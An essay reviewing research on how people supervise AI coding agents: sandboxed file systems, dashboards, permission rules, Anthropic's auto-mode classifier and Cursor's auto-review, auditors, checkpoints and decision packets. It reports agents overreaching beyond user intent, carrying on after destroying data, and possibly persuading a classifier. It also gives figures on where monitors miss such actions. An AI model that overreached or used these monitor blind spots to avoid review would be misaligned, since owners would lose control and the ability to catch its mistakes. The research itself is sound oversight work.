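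Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that supports this kind of review by keeping an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed fewer responses from the user and succeeded as often as agents in the ordinary setup, about 99% of the time. In 11 other tasks, commands had hidden side effects that destroyed data. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. The results don't show whether a busy user would have caught those three.

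YoloFS still interrupts the user when an agent tries to open certain sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leaked password. An agent could likewise ask the owner at once when its next step is irreversible or when most of the remaining work depends on the answer. It can usually save its other questions for a batch. Batches have to stay small, because an owner who works through fifty items on one page still has to stay alert for all fifty.

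### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues tested what happens when software takes over much of the work of tracking agents. They interviewed 14 developers and identified five habits of people who run several agents: planning the work, isolating sessions so they don't interfere with each other, logging decisions, observing progress, and deciding which agent needs attention.

ParallelPilot supports these habits with three tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other, a log summarises each session, and a dashboard gives every task a card. When an agent is stuck or has a question, the task's card turns yellow and blinks, and the developer can click through to the agent's session to respond.

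Sixteen developers from the same company, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on one small project with ParallelPilot and another without it, in a balanced order. They had 20 minutes and six programming tasks per project.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
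| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The number of tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. Participants became much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but the differences in perceived control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

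Some participants saw drawbacks in using ParallelPilot. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agents were doing. Another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation", and a fourth reported "not thinking as hard". Long and colleagues suggest giving developers a quick way back from the overview to the code and decisions behind it.

With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in control. The researchers checked that the reported tasks matched real changes, but they didn't measure whether participants understood or verified the code, and participants didn't have to review it. The study compared all three tools at once, so the higher throughput may have come more from better planning than from the dashboard.

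### Does relieving owners erode their skill?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader complaint in a position paper, arguing that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it and that current agent products make this worse. If they are right, an interface that makes supervision easier could leave owners less able to supervise. The evidence is stronger for some of their premises than for others.

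The argument starts from the premise that agents make serious mistakes that advance testing and checks of finished output don't reliably catch, so people have to supervise them while they work. Agents do miss their own mistakes. In 68% of the damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. But a later check may be enough if software holds an agent's changes until the owner accepts them. Live supervision matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

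Mitchell and colleagues say that good supervision requires expertise in the task, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening, and deliberate thought. The ParallelPilot results fit this claim, since knowing that an agent needed help didn't clearly make participants better at helping it. The expertise needed depends on the decision. Recognising a weak password method takes security training, but deciding whether an old page should stay online takes knowledge of the organisation, which owners are less likely to lose by letting an agent write their code.

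The argument depends on the premise that people lose these abilities when they stop using them. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite research from several fields on declining skill and vigilance, along with early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Brain measurements taken during essay writing are very indirect evidence about whether someone can still catch an agent's mistake.

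Fatigue and unfamiliarity can also be mistaken for a loss of skill. Fatigue builds up during a session and may go away with rest, and it could explain why Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts. Unfamiliarity concerns a particular piece of work, and some ParallelPilot users described it after only 20 minutes. Owners who had lost skill would judge the work badly even when rested and fully informed. Showing a loss of skill would require following owners for months and testing them without AI, which none of these agent experiments did.

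The closest result is from Balepur and colleagues (cited by Salerno and colleagues), who found that students using coding agents were initially better at completing tasks but understood the code less well. This suggests that people may fail to learn a skill when they work with coding agents, but it doesn't suggest that experienced owners lose skills they already have.

The premise that current products make matters worse has better support. Mitchell and colleagues say these products flood people with logs and repeated requests for approval, and that people respond by paying less attention. The Claude Code experiment is consistent with this. But this premise is an argument against long series of prompts, not against short lists, because clicking "yes" fifty times gives people little practice in judgment. Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose also reduce the load on overseers,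 such as letting agents act alone within set limits and using automated checks where no judgment is needed.

The final premise is that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop and don't measure it in a working product. Developers could interrupt the loop by checking approvals against independent reviews before training on them.

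Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. This assumes that people keep control by authorising actions, but owners may be able to intervene well without approving every step. Wu and colleagues cite usage data that fit this idea, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. A senior engineering manager whom Long and colleagues interviewed supervised agents much as one would supervise junior staff, by checking whether their general approach made sense.

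None of this shows that people interrupt at the right moments. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Owners can probably stop approving every step without losing control, but only if they keep examining the direction of the work. Where decisions need technical skill, regularly doing the underlying work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, seems more likely to preserve that skill than adding approval prompts.

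### Lower load and better decisions

People can make worse decisions even when an interface reduces the demands on them. For example, in Ting Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants with no software background supervised 18 agent actions over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

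The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the group that saw everything, by about 20 percentage points. It approved 67% of the unwanted actions it was prompted about, compared with 40% in the other group. The two approval rates aren't directly comparable, because participants who had banned a kind of action received no prompts about it. The rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants with rules spent an average of 129 seconds, including the time to set them, compared with 142 in the other group, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

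Yan's experiment shows that the number of prompts can fall by about 40% while protection gets worse. It doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless, because the groups also differed in other ways, and Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules.

A shorter list is still worth having, since people caught fewer dangerous commands late in a long session and many users have turned prompts off. But the purpose of reducing load is to improve decisions, and a tester who approved Anthropic's dangerous command without reading it might have given the session a very low workload score. Designers therefore also need to count the harmful actions owners stop and the useful ones they allow.

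## Filtering: choosing which items reach the owner

A filter is the set of rules, models and checks that determines which items reach the owner. It can miss an item the owner needed to see, or raise a false alarm by showing the owner an item that didn't need their attention. Changes that reduce misses usually add false alarms, so the designer has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss.

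### From raw output to a short list

Suppose several agents spend a day maintaining a group of websites. The filter first splits their output into items. A workable item is one choice together with its effects, wherever they appear in the files. The owner could miss an important choice if a change to 47 files counted as one item, but would have to read everything if each edited line were its own item.

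The filter then merges duplicates. If forty broken links point to the same retired page, the owner needs to see only one question, as long as one answer suits all forty. If one of the links appears in a contract, that link should stay separate.

Standing rules are instructions the owner gives once to settle a whole class of cases, such as "fix spelling without asking" or "never change a price without asking". They should apply before any model scores the items, because an owner who gave the second rule needs to see every price change, however confident the model is that the new price is right.

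Automatic checks can then remove questions that have a right answer, such as whether a repaired page loads. Software can also look for facts that someone has already written down, so nobody needs to ask the owner why a page exists if last year's notes explain it.

For each remaining item, the filter estimates the stakes (how much harm a wrong choice would do) and the doubt (how likely the agent's choice is to be wrong). Older research suggests that software can estimate how urgent a message is. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013, written around 1999) describes a program trained on about 1,500 emails to predict the harm from reading each one late. The program's estimates correlated at 0.9 with scores that one of the researchers gave 200 new emails by hand. However, the test covered only one person's inbox, and emails carry clues, such as the sender's rank and a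 deadline, that an agent's choice may lack.

Finally, the filter ranks the items and cuts the list. A cut-off based on expected loss is better than a fixed quota, because a quota of ten items a day would include trivia on a quiet day and hide serious items on a day with more than ten of them. The filter should keep everything below the cut-off in a searchable record, with the reason it was removed. The owner can then look up a choice that later causes trouble, and testers can sample the removed items for ones the owner should have seen.

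### When a question is worth asking

The cut-off can be worked out from four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's default, the choice it would make without asking, is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the agent goes ahead with a wrong default.
- *q* is the chance that the owner, once asked, would catch the mistake.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the owner's time and any delay.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the owner pays c and still lets some mistakes through, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

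c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × q × L > c**.

Suppose a deletion has a 5% chance of being wrong, a wrong deletion costs $400, and asking the owner costs $5. If the owner catches every mistake, asking prevents an average loss of $20, so the agent should ask. But if the owner's chance of catching a mistake, q, is 0.136, the share of Anthropic's 1,053 testers who stopped a dangerous command, the expected saving falls to $2.72, less than the cost of asking. The break-even point is q = 0.25.

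When q is low, asking this person this question in this way is a poor safeguard, but that is not a good reason to let the agent go ahead with something dangerous. The designer might raise q by showing which files the command would delete, or might block the command outright.

The rule also assumes that owners never overrule a correct default. If they overrule a correct default with probability *f*, at the same loss L, the condition becomes (p × q − (1 − p) × f) × L > c. In the deletion example, suppose the owner catches every mistake but also overrules one correct default in twenty. The benefit of asking falls from $20 to $1. If the agent is right often enough, asking even a fairly reliable owner can therefore make the outcome worse on average.

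*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a similar condition for a junior AI model that can hand its work to a senior one. Once the junior has finished, it should hand over only if the senior's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of handing over divided by the loss. With the numbers above, a junior that is right 95% of the time should hand over only if the senior is right more than 96.25% of the time.

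This line of reasoning goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment. Horvitz gave each response one value if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't, and the program picked the response with the highest expected value.

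For example, suppose correctly opening a calendar or correctly leaving it closed is worth 1. Opening an unwanted calendar is worth 0, failing to open a wanted one is worth 0.4, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. If the probability that the user wants the calendar is *g*, opening it is worth *g* and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*g*. The program should then do nothing when *g* is below one third, ask when it is between one third and 0.8, and open the calendar above that. The values can change with the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

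The condition p × q × L > c covers only the choice between asking and acting. It also accounts for the chance that the person asked answers wrongly. LookOut could largely leave this out because people know whether they want to schedule a meeting, but they often don't know whether a shell command is safe. So q should be high for questions about what the owner wants and may be very low for technical ones, which is another reason to ask owners mainly about preferences.

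Batching spreads the cost of one interruption over several questions. Horvitz and colleagues valued an alert about several messages by adding up the benefit of each and subtracting the cost of a single, somewhat longer interruption. If the $5 cost in the example consists of $4 for the interruption and $1 for judging the item, a question worth $2.72 doesn't justify an interruption by itself, but it is worth adding to a batch the owner will read anyway. This calculation would let a batch grow almost without limit, because it leaves out how each extra item affects the owner's attention to the others.

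### How long the list should be

Suppose the agents produce 1,000 items, 40 of which need the owner's attention. Filter A has a strict cut-off, and filter B has a lenient one. The owner spends 40 seconds on each item that gets through.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown | 50 | 150 |
| Items shown that needed the owner | 36 | 39 |
| Misses | 4 | 1 |
| False alarms | 14 | 111 |
| Owner's time | 33 minutes | 100 minutes |
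| Right decisions, if the owner judges 90% of the needed items rightly on both lists | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Right decisions, if the owner judges 90% rightly on the short list and 70% on the long one | 32.4 | 27.3 |

Reviewing filter B's longer list takes about 67 more minutes and catches three more mistakes, or roughly 22 minutes per extra catch. That could be worthwhile if the mistakes are serious. But if the longer list makes the owner less careful, B may lead to fewer right decisions even though the filter misses fewer mistakes. B loses its advantage once the owner's accuracy on the long list falls below about 83%.

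The example counts all 40 items equally. Suppose B's list contains everything that A caught plus three more. Even with accuracy at 70%, B is better if each of those three is more than about 3.4 times as important as an ordinary item. A designer therefore needs to know which items a filter misses as well as how many.

The 90% and 70% figures are invented. Attention falls over a long series of approvals, but the best length for the list depends on how steeply it falls for owners judging real choices, which is unknown. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard that gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. In the model, the reviewer becomes less reliable as the guard sends more actions, so the best cut-off depends on how many the reviewer has already seen. A filter that has sent the owner forty questions since the morning should probably hold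 any further questions that are less urgent until the next day.

### Rules written by the owner

Owners know their own preferences, and a written rule applies the same way every time. But a rule shortens the list only if it allows or forbids an action without asking the owner. In Yan's experiment, the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 10 were "allow" and 16 were "never".

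Across the 35 participants, there were 245 unwanted actions. The "ask" rules turned 199 of them into prompts, and people approved 133 of those. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Together, these two kinds of firm rule stopped two thirds of the unwanted actions they covered, while the prompts stopped one third. Participants chose which rules to make firm, so the comparison doesn't prove that firm rules would have protected everyone better. The "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

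Both of the simulated agent's attempts to read private data were unnecessary, so a "never" rule would not have blocked anything it needed. The participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private information.

Yan also tested a design in which a model reviewed each action before the day began. It allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participants. These participants blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group with rules, but the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model shortened the list about as much as the rules did, and no one had to write a policy.

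Narrower rules might work better. Yan suggests that software detect repeated decisions and propose a rule for the owner to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. This would let owners base a rule on cases they had seen, but the study didn't test it.

Software also has to recognise which cases a rule covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending uncertain cases to the owner cut the failures to 11% but raised unnecessary stops and prompts to 7%. In most of the remaining failures, the model was confident in its wrong answer.

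### A separate classifier

A classifier is a model whose job is to sort items, in this case into actions that may go ahead and actions that may not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that routes each action through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own narrow "always allow" rules.
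2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, since the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check on whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

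| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check cut false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also missed more than twice as many of the actions that mattered. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

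Cursor, another maker of coding agents, uses a similar design. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small model that checks actions not already covered by existing permissions or by isolation from the rest of the computer. The model can open files before deciding, so it can check what a script would do. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the model allows actions it should block, so these figures show that it interrupts infrequently but can't establish that it is safe.

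Both products normally return a blocked action to the agent with an explanation, and the agent looks for a safer way. Auto mode involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This saves many prompts and suits the products' purpose of stopping dangerous actions, but it can miss decisions that belong to the owner. Suppose an agent tries to delete an old customer list, the classifier refuses, and the agent archives the list instead. The owner may have had a view on whether to keep the list but never learns that the question came up. A filter built on such a classifier should record these cases as candidates for the owner's list.

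### Questions the agent chooses to ask

The agent's own questions are an obvious source of items, because the agent has the most context on what it was doing when it became unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped the reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get passwords or access, and 11% to get approval.

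Only the choice between approaches clearly resembles an owner decision. Most of the rest are requests for facts, access or permission. An interface that showed the owner every stop would fill the list with items that someone else, or a search, could handle. The percentages are rough because another Claude model grouped the stops.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. This behavior comes partly from training, where Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing over assuming. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which may indicate what its questions leave out.

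To apply the rule for asking, an agent has to estimate p, its chance of being wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well eight language models do this. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or hand the case to a person. In the paper's theory, an agent should hand over a case if its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, which matches the rule for asking when q is 1.

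The models differed widely in when they handed cases over. GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases only when its accuracy fell to about 53%, whereas the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Most models also overestimated their accuracy, with overestimates in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Changing the model behind an agent could therefore make the owner's list considerably longer or shorter, even if nothing else changed.

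One fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made up its own estimate, which lowered its score to about 84%. So training can teach a model to weigh the consequences of each choice, but the model still needs a reliable accuracy estimate. None of the eight models tested is among the leading models of late 2026, and newer ones may estimate accuracy better.

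When several agents share one owner, an agent that decides on its own when to ask has no information about what else is waiting for the owner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information. Each agent can search for it in existing records, ask the human they all share, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it raises the chance that nobody wrote the answer down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, the second has 17% if the first fails, and the third has 10% if the first two fail. After enough failures, asking the owner becomes a better option than searching again.

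An agent with plenty of other work may do better by asking early, because it can keep working while the human answers. Which question the human should answer first depends on everything that is waiting. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always best. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the human's answers are always right and that the chances of a successful search are known, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a real office. The result still favours one filter for all of an owner's agents over letting each agent manage its own questions.

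### An automated auditor

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface of the same name for watching many agents at once. It includes an auditor, a model that inspects work after an agent has done it. The auditor breaks the task into criteria it can verify, looks for evidence in the agent's record and files, and judges each criterion. It then either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back to work with comments.

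The researchers tested auditing on agents that had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. They ran each of four models 50 times, and a larger model from the same family audited the work. One audit raised the completion rate from 10% to 26% for the smallest model, from 54% to 70% and from 44% to 78% for the middle two, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the additional completed runs may have contained wrong answers.

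AgentGUI's auditor removes items that should never have reached the owner, such as a missing file that the agent can produce when told to, but it doesn't choose anything for the owner. The interface may also make discarded material easier to recover. In a study, eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to find a piece of information in an agent's record with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds in an existing viewer, and answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 80%. The researchers told participants where to look, which owners investigating a surprise would have to work out for themselves.

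The agent that reworked 47 files changed how a payment service retried failed requests, and all four of these methods could have worked as designed and still missed that change. An owner's rule would have caught it only if the owner had thought to name payments. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without running its classifier. The agent would have asked only if it had recognised that it was making a choice, and an auditor working from the original request would have found no criterion about the timing of retries. To catch such changes, the filter would also need a step that checks finished work for choices nobody requested, and a rule that sends any such choice involving money to the owner.

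### When to check during a long task

Choosing items partly means choosing when to show them, because a mistake early in a task can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people deal with agents' errors and found a recurring pattern in which people checked whether the result looked right, found where it had gone wrong, corrected that step, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

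Their model uses this pattern to place checkpoints. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next checkpoint is after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 … m) + correct(m) + redo(m … j) + T\*(m − 1)]

Here *m* runs over the steps from i + 1 to j, and T\* is the shortest expected time from a verified step to the end. If a(k) is the chance that the agent gets step k right, the chance that its first error comes at step m is a(i+1) × … × a(m−1) × (1 − a(m)). The program works backwards from the last step, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest expected time at each point.

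An example of the formula's tradeoff is an eight-step shopping task in which the agent needs 20 seconds to redo a step, the figure Zhou and colleagues used. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A checkpoint after step 4 reduces that to three steps and 60 seconds. If the error comes at step 8, the agent redoes one step with or without the checkpoint. With it, the user doesn't have to search the first four steps for the error but does have to make an extra confirmation.

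The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with the single check, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but they lengthened tasks by 4.5% when it came late.

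These savings may not carry over to owners who have other things to do. Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the measured time, and someone who leaves an agent running doesn't sit through that wait. Each checkpoint would interrupt their other work, which the study didn't measure because its participants watched the agent throughout. The agents were also set to get only 87.5% to 93% of steps right, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints. At 87.5%, an eight-step task succeeds about a third of the time.

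The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error, which amounts to setting q to 1. In the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time, so permanently deleting a file counts as no worse than adding the wrong item to a basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. These checkpoints would have to come before the action.

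### When the model that did the work also selects

The simplest filter is to have the agent list the choices its owner should see. But whatever causes an agent to make a mistake can also cause it to leave that mistake off the list. An agent that wrongly believes an old feature flag is unused will remove it and see no reason to ask the owner. Its estimate of p will therefore be lowest in some of the cases where the true p is highest.

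Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 choices are wrong, and an independent filter would flag 40 of them (80%) and miss 10. If the agent does the filtering instead, and 30 of its 50 mistakes come from a false belief that also makes it confident, it might flag only 20% of those 30 and 80% of the other 20. It would then flag 22 mistakes and miss 28, nearly three times as many as the independent filter would miss. If testers had measured the agent's 80% rate on other models' mistakes, they would not have known that it flags fewer of its own.

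The size of this effect in real products is unknown, because none of the studies above measured how often a worker and its selector fail on the same items. But there are signs that the worker's influence matters. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve it. When the company tried leaving in the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach.

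Even with the explanations removed, the two models are not independent. Anthropic's classifier is itself a Claude model, and in most of the misses the company examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The agent presumably interpreted the request too broadly, and the classifier then did the same. Two models with similar training may well misinterpret requests in the same way, and so may AgentGUI's auditor and the agents it checks.

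A selector from a different developer might share fewer of them, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text. It probably helps more to give the selector different information, such as the owner's original request and a direct comparison of the files before and after, instead of the agent's summary. Checks that use no model are better still where they exist, because a program that lists every deleted page won't skip one that seemed sensible to delete.

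## What each item in a decision packet should contain

Once a filter has put an item on the list, the page must show the owner enough to decide it. Rajiv Pant's decision packet, which grew out of the fourteen broken links, is one detailed design for such a page. According to the *Biography of Rajiv Pant*, he is chief product and engineering officer at McClatchy, an American news company.

*The Decision Packet* gives each decision a row with six parts:

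- the item, described in words the owner will understand
- what the agent recommends, and why
- evidence that the owner can check
- the consequences of following the recommendation and of not following it
- options labelled by their outcomes
- a space for notes

When the owner finishes, the page produces a text summary of every answer and note, which the owner pastes back to the agent.

### A weak item and its repair

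In this invented example, an agent maintaining a college's website has found a broken address.

| Part | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Item | LNK-07: legacy slug 404s, no canonical target | The spring brochure sends people to /summer-course, which now shows an error. What should visitors find there? |
| Recommendation and reason | R2, high confidence | Send visitors to the current course list, which is the closest match to the old page. The agent couldn't find out whether anyone still hands out the brochure. |
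| Evidence | See crawl log | Server log showing 212 visits in August; saved copy of the old page; scan of the brochure |
| Consequences | Resolves 404 | *Course list:* visitors see this year's courses but not the brochure's offer. *Old page:* visitors see the offer, which ended in June. *Error:* visitors find nothing and may assume the college has closed the course. |
| Options | Approve / Reject | Send visitors to the course list / Restore the old page with a note that the offer has ended / Leave the error |
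| Note | None | Blank space for a condition, such as "only until the new brochure is out" |

The weak version may be accurate, but "slug" is a programmer's word for the last part of a web address, 404 is the code for a missing page, and R2 refers to a list of remedies the owner has never seen. An owner who pressed "Reject" wouldn't know whether that restored the old page or left the error in place.

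Several decisions can share one set of options if they offer the same choice; otherwise, each row needs its own. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends describing similar options briefly and highlighting how they differ, but warns that every extra option is another one to evaluate. Pant's design includes the consequences of taking the recommendation and of not taking it. With three options, "not taking it" covers two outcomes, so the repaired row gives a consequence for each.

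The note lets the owner set conditions that no button can express. In one of Pant's constructed examples, an engineer reviewing software upgrades holds one back with the note "not until the payments freeze lifts."

Pant leaves it to the owner whether to write a note. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of requiring reasons. Students on a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers had made four of them flawed, for example by having the AI cite invented references. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time. The students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group, and accepted just as many of the sound suggestions as the other group did.

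Among students who didn't simply accept everything, having to write reasons raised the median time from about 120 seconds to 297, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. That delay is acceptable for a decision about payments but excessive for thirty routine upgrades, so a packet might require a note only where a mistake would do serious damage. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "it's reasonable", and some students gave the same reason for every flawed suggestion they rejected. The requirement may have worked partly by slowing people down. These were students doing a class exercise, and owners with more at stake might accept fewer flawed suggestions even without having to write reasons.

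### The packet that collected no decisions

Later in August 2026, Pant finished a research project on a writing-quality tool with a packet of fifteen rows. The buttons, filters and marked recommendations all worked, but Pant made none of the fifteen decisions. The rows read to Pant like "some alien or machine language" because they were full of test codes and vocabulary that made sense only within the session that had produced them.

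The rewritten packet named its reader, opened with a plain introduction and a glossary, and explained what each choice would change. One row now described an idea as "piling up metaphors instead of explaining" and recommended keeping the idea for one more test. Pant then decided all fifteen items in one pass.

This is one person's experience with one packet. Pant had designed the format and had already seen the material once, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement, and nobody measured whether the fifteen decisions were good. Still, Pant could not use the first version despite having commissioned the work and knowing the interface better than anyone, so a reader with less background would probably have done no better.

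Software can catch some of these problems. In strict mode, Pant's page generator rejects a packet that doesn't name its audience or state the required consequences, and it checks for certain unhelpful option labels. Strict or not, it rejects a recommendation that matches none of the options. But an agent could fill every field with jargon and still pass these checks.

Pant suggests a better test, which is to ask someone who hasn't read the chat to explain what each option in a row would do. A second AI model could try this too, but it might correctly interpret jargon that the owner wouldn't understand.

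### Rules that keep the record accurate

**Recommendations start unselected.** Pant's page marks the recommended option but doesn't select it. If the page preselected that option, an owner could copy the summary and give the agent a complete set of answers without making any decisions.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* gives the opposite advice for some products. It suggests listing the most likely option first and, where that makes sense, pre-selecting it so that people can finish without reading the rest. This is convenient when a wrong choice is easy to notice and change, but it is a bad way to collect owner decisions because pre-selecting an option affects what people choose. In a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarised by Columbia Business School, people given two options chose the pre-selected one 27% more often on average. The effect varied considerably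 in size, and the research mostly concerns choices such as retirement saving and organ donation.

*Framing the Default* gives three possible explanations for the effect: keeping the default takes less effort, people interpret it as a recommendation, and people tend to leave things as they are. Leaving every option unselected removes the difference in effort, because agreeing and disagreeing both take one click. It also weakens the tendency to leave things as they are, because the row starts out undecided. People can still be swayed by the recommendation, since the mark openly is one. Pant's rule therefore prevents false records but doesn't remove the agent's influence.

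The summary keeps unanswered items visible by listing them as undecided. The agent can act on the answers it has, within its existing authority, without treating the owner's silence as agreement.

**Each item shows whether it was accepted in bulk.** An owner who has examined thirty routine upgrades as a group shouldn't have to click thirty times to accept them. A button labelled "Take all remaining" asks for confirmation, then accepts the recommendation on every undecided row and marks those rows as accepted in bulk. If the owner later answers one of them individually, that row loses its mark.

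The mark shows how the owner answered, but not how carefully. Someone can study every row before accepting them all at once, or click through them one by one without reading. Pant acknowledges that "considered one by one", the summary's phrase for individual answers, describes only the clicks. A label such as "selected individually" would imply less.

Removing the bulk button might not make owners more selective. Tao and colleagues let a third group of 62 students accept all the suggestions, reject all of them, or accept some. About 32% accepted all eight, half of which were flawed, compared with 31% of the students who had to answer each one separately. Among those who wrote reasons, 16% accepted all eight, but the difference from the group that answered separately wasn't quite statistically significant.

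The bulk button can also act on rows that a filter has hidden. Pant provides a practice packet with three rows: a routine upgrade, a payments upgrade during a freeze, and an emergency switch for payments. Choosing "Routine only" hides the second and third rows, but "Take all remaining" still applies to all three. An owner who filters the page, reads the one visible row and confirms the bulk action will also approve the payments upgrade by mistake, although the record will correctly mark that approval as bulk.

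Pant recommends settling the exceptions first, then checking how many rows remain before using the button. That works only if the owner remembers to do it. The button would be safer if it accepted only the visible rows, or if the confirmation message named every row about to be accepted. Pant also suggests putting the routine items in a separate packet.

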